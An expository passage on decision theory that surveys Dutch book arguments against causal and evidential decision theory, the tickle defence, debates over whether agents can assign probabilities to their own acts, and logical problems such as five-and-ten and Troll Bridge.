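The commenter argued that the book fails for agents that give every act some probability because they explore, occasionally taking a random act instead of the one they prefer. Suppose a CDT agent one-boxes at random 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees when it will. The box is then full with probability 0.01, which gives one-boxing a causal value of $0.10 and an evidential value of $10. A certificate paying U − 0.10 is worth about $0.10 in advance. The bookie sells it for $0.08 and offers to buy it back for $0.04 during the choice. The agent prefers to take both boxes and sell, and 99% of the time it does this and loses $0.04. But if it one-boxes at random without having sold, the certificate pays $9.90. On average, the bookie loses about $0.06.

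If the agent could choose to sell or keep the certificate even during a slip, then according to the commenter it would keep it, because it knows that a slip into one-boxing comes with a full box. The causal value of $0.10 applies to one-boxing on purpose.

Demski replied that this agent escapes only because it doesn't follow CDT's advice. CDT ranks "one-box and sell" above "one-box and keep", so it advises selling whichever act the agent takes, and he argued that a theory's advice can be wrong even if the agent never follows it. This is weaker than the original claim because it doesn't require any actual agent to be certain to lose money. Another commenter proposed a further defense of CDT, which is to define the act as whatever the agent's program decides and treat slips as part of the environment. Deciding to one-box then has probability zero, and the bookie can't sell a certificate on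 it.

A case from the comments on *Dutch-Booking CDT* raises a further difficulty. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. Being hit by a cosmic ray lowers its payoff by another 1,000 utils and can scramble its circuits. The agent would hardly ever go right unless a ray had hit it, so edt(right) is close to −1,010 while cdt(right) is about −10. The commenter Diffractor observed that a bookie might try to get the agent to go right by offering a bet that costs 1 util and pays 12 if it goes right unharmed. With this bet, going right is worth +1 and is the best act, so it is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. The difference between edt(right) and cdt(right) that the bookie hoped to exploit therefore disappears.

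Demski's answer was to shrink the bets until they can't affect the choice. Suppose the probability of a ray is one in a million and that of exploration is one in a billion. Before the choice, the agent pays a millionth of a util for a bet, worth about two millionths, that pays 2 utils if the agent goes right and a ray has hit it. During the choice, the bookie gives the agent a tenth of a millionth to take the other side. The two bets cancel, so the agent loses nine-tenths of a millionth of a util.

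These figures don't quite work. If the agent considers going right, it still thinks a ray has a one-in-a-million chance, so by taking the other side it would lose two millionths on average and earn only a tenth of a millionth. It will accept the second bet only if it also goes left.

The certificate from 2020 fixes this. With it, the agent gains about 1,000 utils if it goes right after a ray and loses about a thousandth of a util if it goes right without one. Under the causal expectations, this gain and loss balance exactly, so the agent will sell the certificate whichever path it considers, and holding it gives the agent no reason to go right. In advance, the certificate is worth about a thousandth of a util, because nearly every turn to the right follows a ray. The bookie must still ensure that the sale stands if a ray strikes after the agent has decided to go left and sell. Otherwise the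 agent, like the exploring agent, may collect 1,000 utils.

Keeping the stakes low is also Demski's general answer to the worry that buying a certificate might change what the agent does. The bookie can divide every payment by 1,000. This fails only if two acts are exactly tied, or if the agent believes that accepting the bet would bring about something very bad. Ordinary Dutch book arguments also assume that betting doesn't change what the agent does. For example, people can bet on an election in which they vote, and nobody usually asks whether the bet will change their vote.

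### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give an argument that doesn't require the agent to be unsure about an act it never takes. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys contains money with probability 0.25, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. According to EDT, he should buy neither.

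A CDT buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. At this stage he loses money only in expectation, since he finds $3 a quarter of the time.

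To make the loss certain, the seller approaches the CDT buyer on Monday, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other uncertain event and expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too, so the fault lies in how the buyer will choose on Tuesday.

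The seller seems to have an unfair advantage because she has a prediction of what the buyer will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove this advantage by having an outsider make the prediction and fill the boxes, which the seller never opens. A calculation can also replace the outsider. If the buyer is a deterministic program, running a copy of it shows which box to leave empty, and the contents of both boxes are then logical facts. Because this prediction is never wrong, a CDT program that buys a box is certain to lose its $1, even without a Monday offer. The program can't protect itself by working out which box it will take, because it would then expect that box to be empty and prefer the other.

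A weak predictor is enough. If it is right 55% of the time, the seller can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer then loses about $0.05 on average, while the causal value of his purchase is at least $0.05. As evidence that people are this predictable, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against visitors. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had won 61% more often than it had lost.

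### Replies from defenders of causal decision theory

The buyer could toss a coin. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the box he takes contains money at least half the time and he makes $0.50 on average. But standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that looks best, so a CDT agent may never toss one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller might be able to empty both boxes on seeing the buyer reach for a coin. Tossing it would then make the buyer lose money, so CDT advises against it and he picks a box as before.

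They also consider changes to CDT itself. The buyer could follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would plan to buy nothing rather than pay $0.20, which avoids the certain loss, but without the Monday stage he still buys a box and loses money on average. Alternatively, he could have several sets of probabilities at once and judge each purchase by the least favourable set. He then buys neither box but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as most causal theorists want. This version requires dropping the idea that an agent should always be willing to take one side or the other of a bet.

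Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends CDT by denying that it recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer evaluate his options with the credences he had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks an option must still look best at the moment the buyer chooses it. Once the buyer settles on the first box, he expects it to be empty, so he can't rationally choose it. The same goes for the second box. He can't rationally settle on taking neither, because he would then expect both to be full, so he should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT buyer and has no reason to pay on Monday.

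If the predictor can foresee it, as a copy of a deterministic program would, Schwarz is less sure of his answer. No choice is stable, and neither is staying undecided. He is inclined to say that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but can understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. In that case, a buyer who expects to choose foolishly on Tuesday might sensibly pay the $0.20. So the part of the defence Schwarz is most confident in doesn't apply when the contents of the boxes are facts about the buyer's own program.

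The version of CDT the agent follows also matters in another proposed Dutch book, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent may press a button. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and earns $1 if the predictor expected the agent not to press. Afterwards the agent can take a bet that pays $0.50 if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. The agent trusts the predictor, so it will take the bet.

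| | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

If the agent starts out thinking it more likely than not that the predictor expected it to press, pressing has the higher causal value, so it presses and loses $0.50 for certain. Under EDT it should not press, and it can expect to gain $0.50. Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the agent's starting credence should not last. If it becomes convinced that it won't press, it also becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw this, and not pressing then looks best. Of the three stable states (pressing, not pressing and being evenly undecided), not pressing has the highest expected payoff. A version of CDT that requires the best stable state avoids the loss, but a version that accepts any stable state may not. This reply works because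 the problem has a good stable state, which the two-box problem lacks when the predictor can foresee everything.

Other causal theorists accept that their agents will sometimes lose money in this way but deny that this makes them irrational. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. If the predictor expects the agent to take A, it puts $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it expects B, the money goes in C and the bill in A, and if it expects C, the money goes in A and the bill in B. Once the agent has picked A, an assistant removes C as an option and offers to switch the agent to B for $60. The causal value of B is $70 higher than that of A, however likely the agent thinks it is to switch, so the agent pays. The same happens if it starts with B or C. The box it ends up with is worth nothing on average, so over many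 rounds the agent loses an average of $60 per round. If the predictor were never wrong, the agent would be certain to lose $60.

Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally ruin a shared pasture. An agent that can't bind its later self is like a series of separate people, who may each choose rationally but lose as a group. Schwarz, who also defends CDT, rejects the comparison because people who graze too many animals want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total payoff at both stages. He attributes the loss to the boxes the agent faces. A predictor who foresees the switch leaves a $100 bill in the CDT agent's first box, but an EDT agent that won't switch has no bill in its box. Gallow doesn't think causal theorists can use that excuse, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would keep its $60 in the same environment.

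## One agent betting on a fact tied to its own choice

A more direct way to attack an EDT agent is to trade tickets with it on a mathematical fact that its act is evidence about. Let X be the claim that a certain distant digit of pi is even. The digit was chosen by a predictor who can compute the digits of pi and who predicts the agent's act with 80% accuracy, whichever act it takes. She chose an even digit if she expected a and an odd digit if she expected b. The agent knows the digit's position, but neither it nor the bookie can compute the digit. The agent thinks the two acts equally likely, so P(X | a) = 0.8, P(X | b) = 0.2 and P(X) = 0.5.

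A ticket pays $1 if X is true. Before the choice, the agent prices the ticket at $0.50. During the choice, it prices the ticket at $0.80 if the agent takes a and $0.20 if the agent takes b. Suppose the bookie sells the agent the ticket for $0.50 and then offers to buy it back at the new price.

| Case | Agent's probability | Total if it sells the ticket back | Total if it keeps the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
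| Takes a, digit even | 0.4 | +$0.30 | +$0.50 |
| Takes a, digit odd | 0.1 | +$0.30 | −$0.50 |
| Takes b, digit even | 0.1 | −$0.30 | +$0.50 |
| Takes b, digit odd | 0.4 | −$0.30 | −$0.50 |

The bookie makes $0.30 if the agent takes b, but loses $0.30 if it takes a. The bookie could decline to buy the ticket back after a, but then the agent wins $0.50 if the digit is even. To eliminate every case where the agent wins, the bookie would have to buy the ticket for less than $0.50 from an agent that values it at $0.80. Demski's certificate worked against CDT because the agent valued it less during the choice than before, whichever act it considered. This can't happen to an EDT agent, because its prices during the choice average to its earlier price: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

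### Why the bets can't lose in every case

The same reasoning covers any number of acts, facts and bets. Let F be the agent's total gain or loss on bets it makes before choosing, and G its total on bets it makes while choosing. An EDT agent accepts the earlier bets only if E(F) is at least zero. It combines act a with a later bet only if E(G | a) is at least zero, because it could have taken a and refused the bet. The same goes for b. So:

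E(F + G) = E(F) + P(a) · E(G | a) + P(b) · E(G | b) ≥ 0

If the agent lost money in every row of the table, this average would be negative. The agent must therefore at least break even in some row it thinks possible. That row may be mathematically impossible, as long as the agent hasn't ruled it out. If the agent accepts only bets with a positive expected gain, it must make money in some row, so there is no weak Dutch book either.

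The proof assumes that the agent uses a single set of probabilities and forecasts its own acts correctly. Suppose b is worth $1 more to the agent than a, apart from any tickets. Even if the agent holds the ticket on X, a is worth $0.80 and b is worth $1.20, so it will choose b. If it thinks beforehand that the acts are equally likely, it will buy the ticket for $0.50 and sell it for $0.20 once it has chosen b, losing $0.30 whether the digit is even or odd. But an agent that had forecast its act correctly would have valued the ticket at $0.20 from the start. If the agent couldn't yet tell what it would do, the bookie was relying on knowledge the agent lacked.

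A ticket can also change what the agent does. If the acts are otherwise equally good, an agent holding the ticket will take a, because taking a makes the ticket worth $0.80. An agent that foresees this gains $0.30 on average by buying the ticket for $0.50. If it instead sells the bookie such a ticket for $0.50, it will take b and again gain $0.30 on average. The acts stay equally likely only if the bookie keeps the stakes too small to affect the choice.

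The proof also requires that accepting a bet is not itself evidence about X, that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on its policy for other situations, and that the agent has no copies whose winnings it counts along with its own.

In a longer series of bets, an agent might plan one thing and later do another, like the CDT buyer who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's purchase. Demski argued in 2020 that this doesn't happen to an EDT agent when payoffs depend only on acts. The possible sequences of observations and acts form a tree. The agent's act determines which branch it goes down but doesn't change the payoffs on other branches, so a later choice matters only on the branch where the agent makes it. Its contribution to expected utility at the start is the probability of reaching that point multiplied by the expected utility the agent will assign to the choice there.

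For example, suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $10 if X is true, and sees a 50% chance that it will take a and then be offered $6 for the ticket. If that happens, it will keep the ticket, which is worth $8 at that point. At the start of the tree, planning to keep the ticket adds 0.5 × $8 = $4 to the agent's expected value, while planning to sell it adds 0.5 × $6 = $3. The agent therefore prefers the same choice at the start as it will later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches more formal results about when expected utility maximisers keep their properties over time.

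Newcomb's problem satisfies Demski's condition, but a version in which the agent first sees inside the opaque box does not. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an EDT agent that pays $1 to avoid looking. It knows it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent would rather commit to taking one box, but it cannot.

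### Paying for good news

The proof covers bets that the agent can refuse while still taking the same act. It does not cover a charge for the act itself. Suppose the agent already holds the $10 ticket on X, and the bookie charges $1 for taking a, while b is free:

E(U | a) = 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

E(U | b) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

The EDT agent pays the dollar. But the digit is already even or odd, and either way the agent ends up $1 poorer than if it had taken b. Isaacs and Levinstein trace this complaint to the philosopher David Lewis, who accused EDT of following an irrational policy of managing the news.

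The bookie is certain to make $1, but the agent isn't certain to lose money overall, because with the ticket included it ends up with $9 or −$1. Selling the agent the ticket first doesn't give the bookie a Dutch book either. Without a ticket the agent would take b and keep its money, so it will pay at most $7 for one. If it pays $7 and then $1 to take a, it gains $2 if the digit is even and loses $8 if it is odd. The dollar looks like a sure loss only if we compare the two acts while holding the digit fixed, as CDT does.

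Whether the agent wastes its dollar depends on why its act and the digit are correlated. Suppose the person choosing the digits can predict the agent's choices 80% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, each with a new digit and a free $10 ticket, an agent that always pays finishes with about $7,000, while one that never pays finishes with about $2,000.

Now suppose she can't predict choices and only knows which act the agent is inclined towards at the start of each round. The agent is inclined towards *a* in half the rounds and *b* in the other half. She chooses an even digit if the agent is inclined towards *a* and an odd digit if it is inclined towards *b*. Past agents followed their inclinations 80% of the time, so the digit was still even in 80% of the recorded rounds where agents took *a* and 20% of those where they took *b*. But an agent that always takes *a* will find an even digit in only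 half the rounds. It collects about $5,000 on its tickets and pays the bookie $1,000. An agent that never pays the bookie keeps all $5,000.

### The tickle defence

An agent that notices its inclination can avoid this waste. If it feels inclined to take a, it already knows that the digit is even, so paying $1 to take a gives it no further good news. This is the idea behind the tickle defence of EDT, which Eells developed. In the smoking case, the gene can make people smoke only by affecting their beliefs and desires, for example by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has the bad news, so smoking gives them no more of it.

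Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and C the common cause, such as the gene. Given T, the common cause makes no further difference to the probability of the act:

P(a | T and C) = P(a | T and not C)

So, given T, the act makes no difference to the probability of C. An agent certain of T therefore learns nothing about C from its act, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

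Philosophers disagree about how an agent would come to know T. Richard Jeffrey proposed that it should choose by the probabilities it expects to have once it has decided. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent leans towards the act that looks better and revises its probabilities. In his model, an EDT agent that starts Newcomb's problem undecided will probably still take one box. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the tickle defence works on an adequate account of deliberation. In his model, as Khan explains, the probabilities of a state given each act move towards each other as the agent deliberates, until the act is no longer evidence about the state.

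If both probabilities move at the same rate, which Khan considers a plausible version, P(X | a) falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and P(X | b) rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent with the $10 ticket prefers a until the difference between the two probabilities falls below 0.1. The better news is then worth less than $1, so the agent takes b. It would end up refusing to pay however the difference disappeared, just as Huttegger's agent always ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The way the difference disappears matters more in Death in Damascus. In a version where running reduces the payoff by 1 util, Khan finds that the agent may end up staying or running, depending on its starting probabilities.

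A predictable shift like this would allow a real Dutch book. At the start, the agent buys a $1 ticket on X from the bookie for $0.80, to be called off if the agent takes b, and sells the bookie another for $0.20, to be called off if the agent takes a. When both probabilities have reached 0.5, the agent sells back the first ticket and buys back the second for $0.50 each, on the same conditions. It loses $0.30 either way, on the first ticket if it takes a and on the second if it takes b.

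The proof requires an agent to use a single set of probabilities, and this agent loses because it doesn't. If it knows that its probability will end up at 0.5, it should start there. An agent that learns something it could not have predicted, such as which act it is inclined towards, need not be exploitable, because the value of its first ticket might rise to $1 or fall to nothing.

The tickle defence also requires a lot of self-knowledge. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* points out that agents can be uncertain about their own credences and utilities. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses this uncertainty to repair the smoking case by imagining agents that don't know their utility function and can't read their own source code. Choosing to smoke could still be evidence of what these agents want. One critic replied that such an agent is inconsistent, because it uses its actual utilities to evaluate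 smoking but ignores them when estimating how likely it is to be a smoke-lover.

Isaacs and Levinstein give a case in which someone can pay for news and there is no predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. After each round, they erase his memory of it. John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is, but he is sure he makes the same choice every time.

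If he doesn't pay, he thinks torture is 90% likely. If he pays, the two lights must be either red and red, which leaves the probability of torture at 90%, or green and red, which makes it 50%. Paying therefore lowers his estimate to between 50% and 90%, and if he cares enough about torture, EDT recommends paying. Paying the dollar doesn't affect the coin or any later decision. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result depends on a disputed view of how to reason about one's place in time, and that on a rival view paying is no better news than refusing. A requirement like Jeffrey's would plausibly change EDT's recommendation too, but they doubt that such requirements are sound, because sometimes no act satisfies them.

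### When the fact depends on the agent's reasoning

Knowing one's motives helps less when X depends on the result of one's reasoning. Suppose the person choosing the digit runs a copy of the agent's program and picks an even digit if the copy returns a. An agent that knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule knows the program and its input, but it doesn't know the output until it has chosen. Before then, it might give each output a probability of 0.5. If it learned that the copy had returned a, its probability of taking a would rise to 1. The equation behind the tickle defence therefore fails, and taking a is still evidence that the digit is even.

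The copy carries information that the agent lacks about the act, unlike a questionnaire that the agent remembers filling in. An agent built to refuse any act it can prove it will take can never work out this information before it chooses.

Some people think the tickle defence also works for many mathematical facts. In an online discussion, one contributor tried to find a logical fact that affects both an agent's choice and something that should be unrelated to that choice. The best candidate was a fact about how probable a law of physics is before any observations, where the law affects both how much gum agents chew and how many planets there are. The contributor concluded that this example fails because the law would have to affect chewing through the agent's impulses, and an agent that already knew its impulses would learn nothing about planets by chewing gum.

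If an agent sometimes acts on impulse against its own conclusion, its acts might still correlate with odd things. The contributor gave the answer already proposed for CDT, which is to evaluate only the conclusion and treat impulsive acts as part of the environment.

The same contributor asked whether "logical EDT" (EDT with logical uncertainty included) differs from EDT. It seems to differ little. A system that learns from past records will use its act as evidence about digits, just as it uses clouds as evidence about rain. To prevent this, its designer would have to force P(X | a) and P(X | b) to be equal. If the correlation is real, a bookie with the same records could then buy tickets on X for $0.50 whenever the agent took a, and make $0.30 per ticket on average. The agent would not be certain to lose, because its probabilities would still be consistent with each other.

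### Whether an agent can put odds on its own act

The price of $0.50 before the choice assumes that the agent can give probabilities to its own acts. Spohn and another philosopher, Isaac Levi, argued that it shouldn't do this while deliberating. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, notes that a ban on such probabilities must extend to anything correlated with the act. Otherwise the agent could work out the forbidden probability:

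P(a) = (P(X) − P(X | b)) / (P(X | a) − P(X | b)) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

A deliberating agent would therefore have no probability for the digit being even, and no price for the first ticket.

Spohn argues that when people bet on their own acts, they care about how much they can win and not about the odds. Suppose *b* is worth $4 more to the agent than *a*. Suppose also that a ticket costs $10 and pays $15 if the agent takes *a*. The agent should buy it and take *a*, because the $5 gain exceeds the $4 lost by giving up *b*. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds, but its $2 gain is too small to make taking *a* worthwhile. No single betting rate describes both decisions. Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the agent is certain to take *a* after buying the ticket.

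Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers an agent that prefers act *a* to act *b*. The agent should be willing to pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it takes *a*, because it can make the ticket pay out by taking *a*. If its credence equals its betting rate, it must then be certain that it will take *a*. Levi holds that an act the agent is certain not to take isn't available to it. Only the best acts would then be available, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

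Rabinowicz compares this agent to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Likewise, an agent may be willing to take *a* and buy the ticket without being willing to buy the ticket whatever it does. Levi answers that an agent choosing among such combinations controls both parts, so it has no reason for doubt. He adds that his argument applies only if credences equal betting rates. Agents can have other credences about their acts, but he thinks these are useless for deliberation.

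In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the idea that credences are betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he might lie awake worrying. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. Hájek also points out that EDT, on its usual reading, needs probabilities for acts to define P(o | a). Rabinowicz thinks EDT could do without them by treating some conditional probabilities as basic. In that case the agent would still have its prices of $0.80 and $0.20 during the choice.

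Rabinowicz also describes a bet that need not influence the act. The agent commits to a price for a ticket on *a* before it knows whether it will have to buy or sell. If it has no idea which, the commitment gives it no reason to favour either act. A cautious agent that judges a price by the worse of the two possibilities will then accept only the price that matches its credence. Rabinowicz admits that in practice people usually have some idea which side they will get.

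Defenders of act probabilities also deny that these probabilities lead to bad reasoning. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes the reply that, although nobody should choose an act because they are likely to choose it, an act's probability need not enter into its own expected utility. Joyce (2007) goes further in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, arguing that deliberating agents are free to believe what they like about their own acts, because these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that the beliefs create their own evidence. He argues that this evidence can outweigh earlier correlations between acts and states, and concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to EDT.

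Other philosophers propose that deliberating agents should treat their acts as independent of the past, which would make EDT take both boxes too. One argument is that a gambling addict's past lapses are evidence that she will gamble again but give her no reason to do it. Schwarz and Ahmed both reject the proposal. While the addict is still undecided, her history can be evidence of what she will do without affecting what she should do.

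In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a milder version of Levi and Spohn's view. They compare a deliberating agent to a mechanical arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The board may keep a record of the previous arrival time, but nobody should rely on the board until the new time appears. Similarly, an agent may have an earlier estimate of what it will do, but deliberation suspends that estimate. They think part of the dispute is about whether to call the suspended estimate a credence.

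Even under a strict ban, a bookie could sell the ticket on X for $0.50 the day before, because Levi allows agents to give probabilities to choices they aren't yet making. But the proof shows that this can't lead to a certain loss for an EDT agent that meets the proof's assumptions. The ban weakens the case against CDT more, because an agent that is already deliberating when the bookie offers Demski's certificate would have no price for it.

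## Proofs about acts the agent does not take

The proof that a bookie can't make an EDT agent lose for certain through bets on its own choice requires the agent's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but not to be accurate. They can be badly wrong about acts the agent never takes. If an agent expects disaster from crossing a bridge and so never crosses it, nothing that happens will contradict that expectation. An agent that can reason about its own program may even reach such an expectation by proof.

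### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants money can take either $5 or $10. In standard logic, a false statement implies every statement, so an agent that can prove it will not take the $10 can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $0, or that it gets a million dollars. If it acts on the $0 proof, it takes the $5.

It may seem that a sensible agent could never prove that it will turn down the $10. But it can, with the help of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a system of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Let □S mean that the system can prove S, and let ⊢ mean that it proves whatever comes next. Löb's theorem is:

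If ⊢ □S → S, then ⊢ S

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. So even a reliable system can prove this conditional only for sentences it can prove anyway, though one might expect it to do so for every S. When S is a contradiction, the theorem implies Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

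Suppose an agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Let S be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own program.
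4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Each step is valid, and S is true in the logician's sense. The agent's mistake is using S to predict what would happen if it took the $10.

This agent uses proofs where an EDT agent uses probabilities. Demski still counts it as a version of EDT in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), because both agents judge an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. If an agent with probabilities proved that it would not take the $10, it would assign that act probability zero, and E(U | $10) would be undefined.

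The usual repair is the chicken rule, which has the agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. As long as its logic is consistent, it can then never find such a proof. An agent that assigns probabilities to its acts can follow the same rule by taking any act with probability zero. It could also take any act whose probability falls below a small ε, or explore by taking each act at random with probability ε. These stronger rules give it some experience of every act.

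### Holding a false price for free

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered an agent whose conditional expectations come from a market that meets the logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues. Each day the agent faces a new five-and-ten problem, with a payoff of 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. The agent takes whichever option has the higher conditional expectation at that day's prices.

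Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It trades in called-off bets, which the market refunds unless the agent takes a particular act. With these bets it keeps the expected payoff of taking the $5 at 0.5 and that of taking the $10 close to 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the $5, because its prices were right, and the market refunds its bets about the $10. It has as much money the next day as before, so it can repeat this forever. Other traders may bet that the $10 is worth more, but the market refunds those bets too, so they never earn enough to outbid the first trader.

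The market need not prevent this, even though it is easy to refute the claim that the agent takes the $10 and gets less than the full payoff of 1. The price of that claim has to approach zero, but so does the price of "the agent takes the $10", and the conditional probability is a ratio of two small prices. If the agent takes the $10 with probability 0.001, and takes it and receives the full payoff with probability 0.00001, then its probability of the full payoff given the $10 is only 1%. Correcting the mistake would earn a trader about a tenth of a cent per $1 ticket. If both prices keep shrinking fast enough, the total profit from correcting them stays small.

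The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that the agent will take the $10 in this case if the market gives probability 1 to anything already proved and its prices always follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This solution doesn't help when the agent can't prove what an act pays and has to learn it from experience.

Exploration helps with that. If the agent takes the $10 at random on one day in a hundred, the rich trader has to pay out on bets it sold for almost nothing, and it eventually runs out of money. The agent then takes the $10 nearly every day. But an agent that explores will sooner or later try something disastrous, as in Demski's example of a button that destroys the world. The bounded agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer explore more selectively. They would try the $10 because a hypothesis predicts a larger reward for taking it than they expect to get.

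Exploration can also mislead the agent, because a random act may have different consequences from a deliberate one. Another of Garrabrant's examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor, a market, has no more information than the agent. The payoff is (A + 100p)/1000, where A is the number of dollars the agent takes and p is the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent known to always take the $5 would get 0.105 each day, while one known to always take the $10 would get 0.01. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so p is the same whichever act the agent tries. Given p, taking the $10 always pays 0.005 more, so the agent learns to take it and misses the larger payoff.

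### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents Eisenstat's results on a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An earlier version without the troll appeared in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, as a counterexample to the idea that the lengths of proofs could show which logical counterfactuals are true.

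The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its axioms prove and 0 to whatever they refute. If P(cross) = 0 it crosses, and if P(stay) = 0 it stays. Otherwise it follows EDT, and stays if the two acts are tied. The only reason for crossing that the troll considers bad is that P(cross) = 0.

Suppose the agent gives probability zero only to claims that its axioms refute. Then it would cross for the bad reason only if its axioms refuted something it went on to do, which would make them inconsistent. If they are consistent, the bridge is safe. The agent can't prove that its axioms are consistent, but it might be 99% sure of a safe crossing. Crossing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it seems the agent should cross.

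Let S be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent then gives S a probability of 1.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can't have done so because crossing looked better, since it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. The only other reason its program allows is that P(cross) = 0.
3. This is the bad reason, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
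4. So if S is provable, S is true: □S → S.
5. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S.

The agent is now certain of S, so E(U | cross) = −10 and it stays. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's 99% confidence, so it works for any other starting probability. It also works if the explosion causes a loss of a millionth of a util instead of 10, in which case the agent still gives up a likely +10. The rule for ties makes little difference, because if the agent crosses when the acts are tied, the troll can treat a tie as a bad reason too.

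In a version without probabilities, the agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This agent also refuses to cross. Demski finds its refusal understandable, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe and has no way to weigh a small risk. But he is bothered by its certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. An agent with probabilities can weigh risks, so its refusal looks like a plain mistake.

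Experience doesn't reliably teach the agent to cross. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to explore, and the troll also blows up the bridge on those random crossings. Demski reports, without writing out the proof, that an EDT agent using a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, until it finds the argument above and stops. A trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning may also fail to cross in this setup, but only if it starts out pessimistic. If it starts out expecting a safe crossing, it keeps crossing.

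### Disputes over the agent's reasoning

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", after the case in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its own logic is inconsistent. The tickle defence relies on the agent noticing its own motives, but an agent could know all its beliefs and desires and still not know whether its axioms are consistent. Demski has defended EDT against similar objections elsewhere, but says those defences fail here.

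Some readers thought the agent was reasoning correctly, because anyone who knew its program and saw it cross would be right to expect an explosion. Demski agrees that an onlooker should expect one, but doesn't think the agent should choose on that basis. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger will force checkmate in four moves. It would be strange for the player to reject the move on the grounds that only poor players endanger their queen and a poor player would bungle the next three moves.

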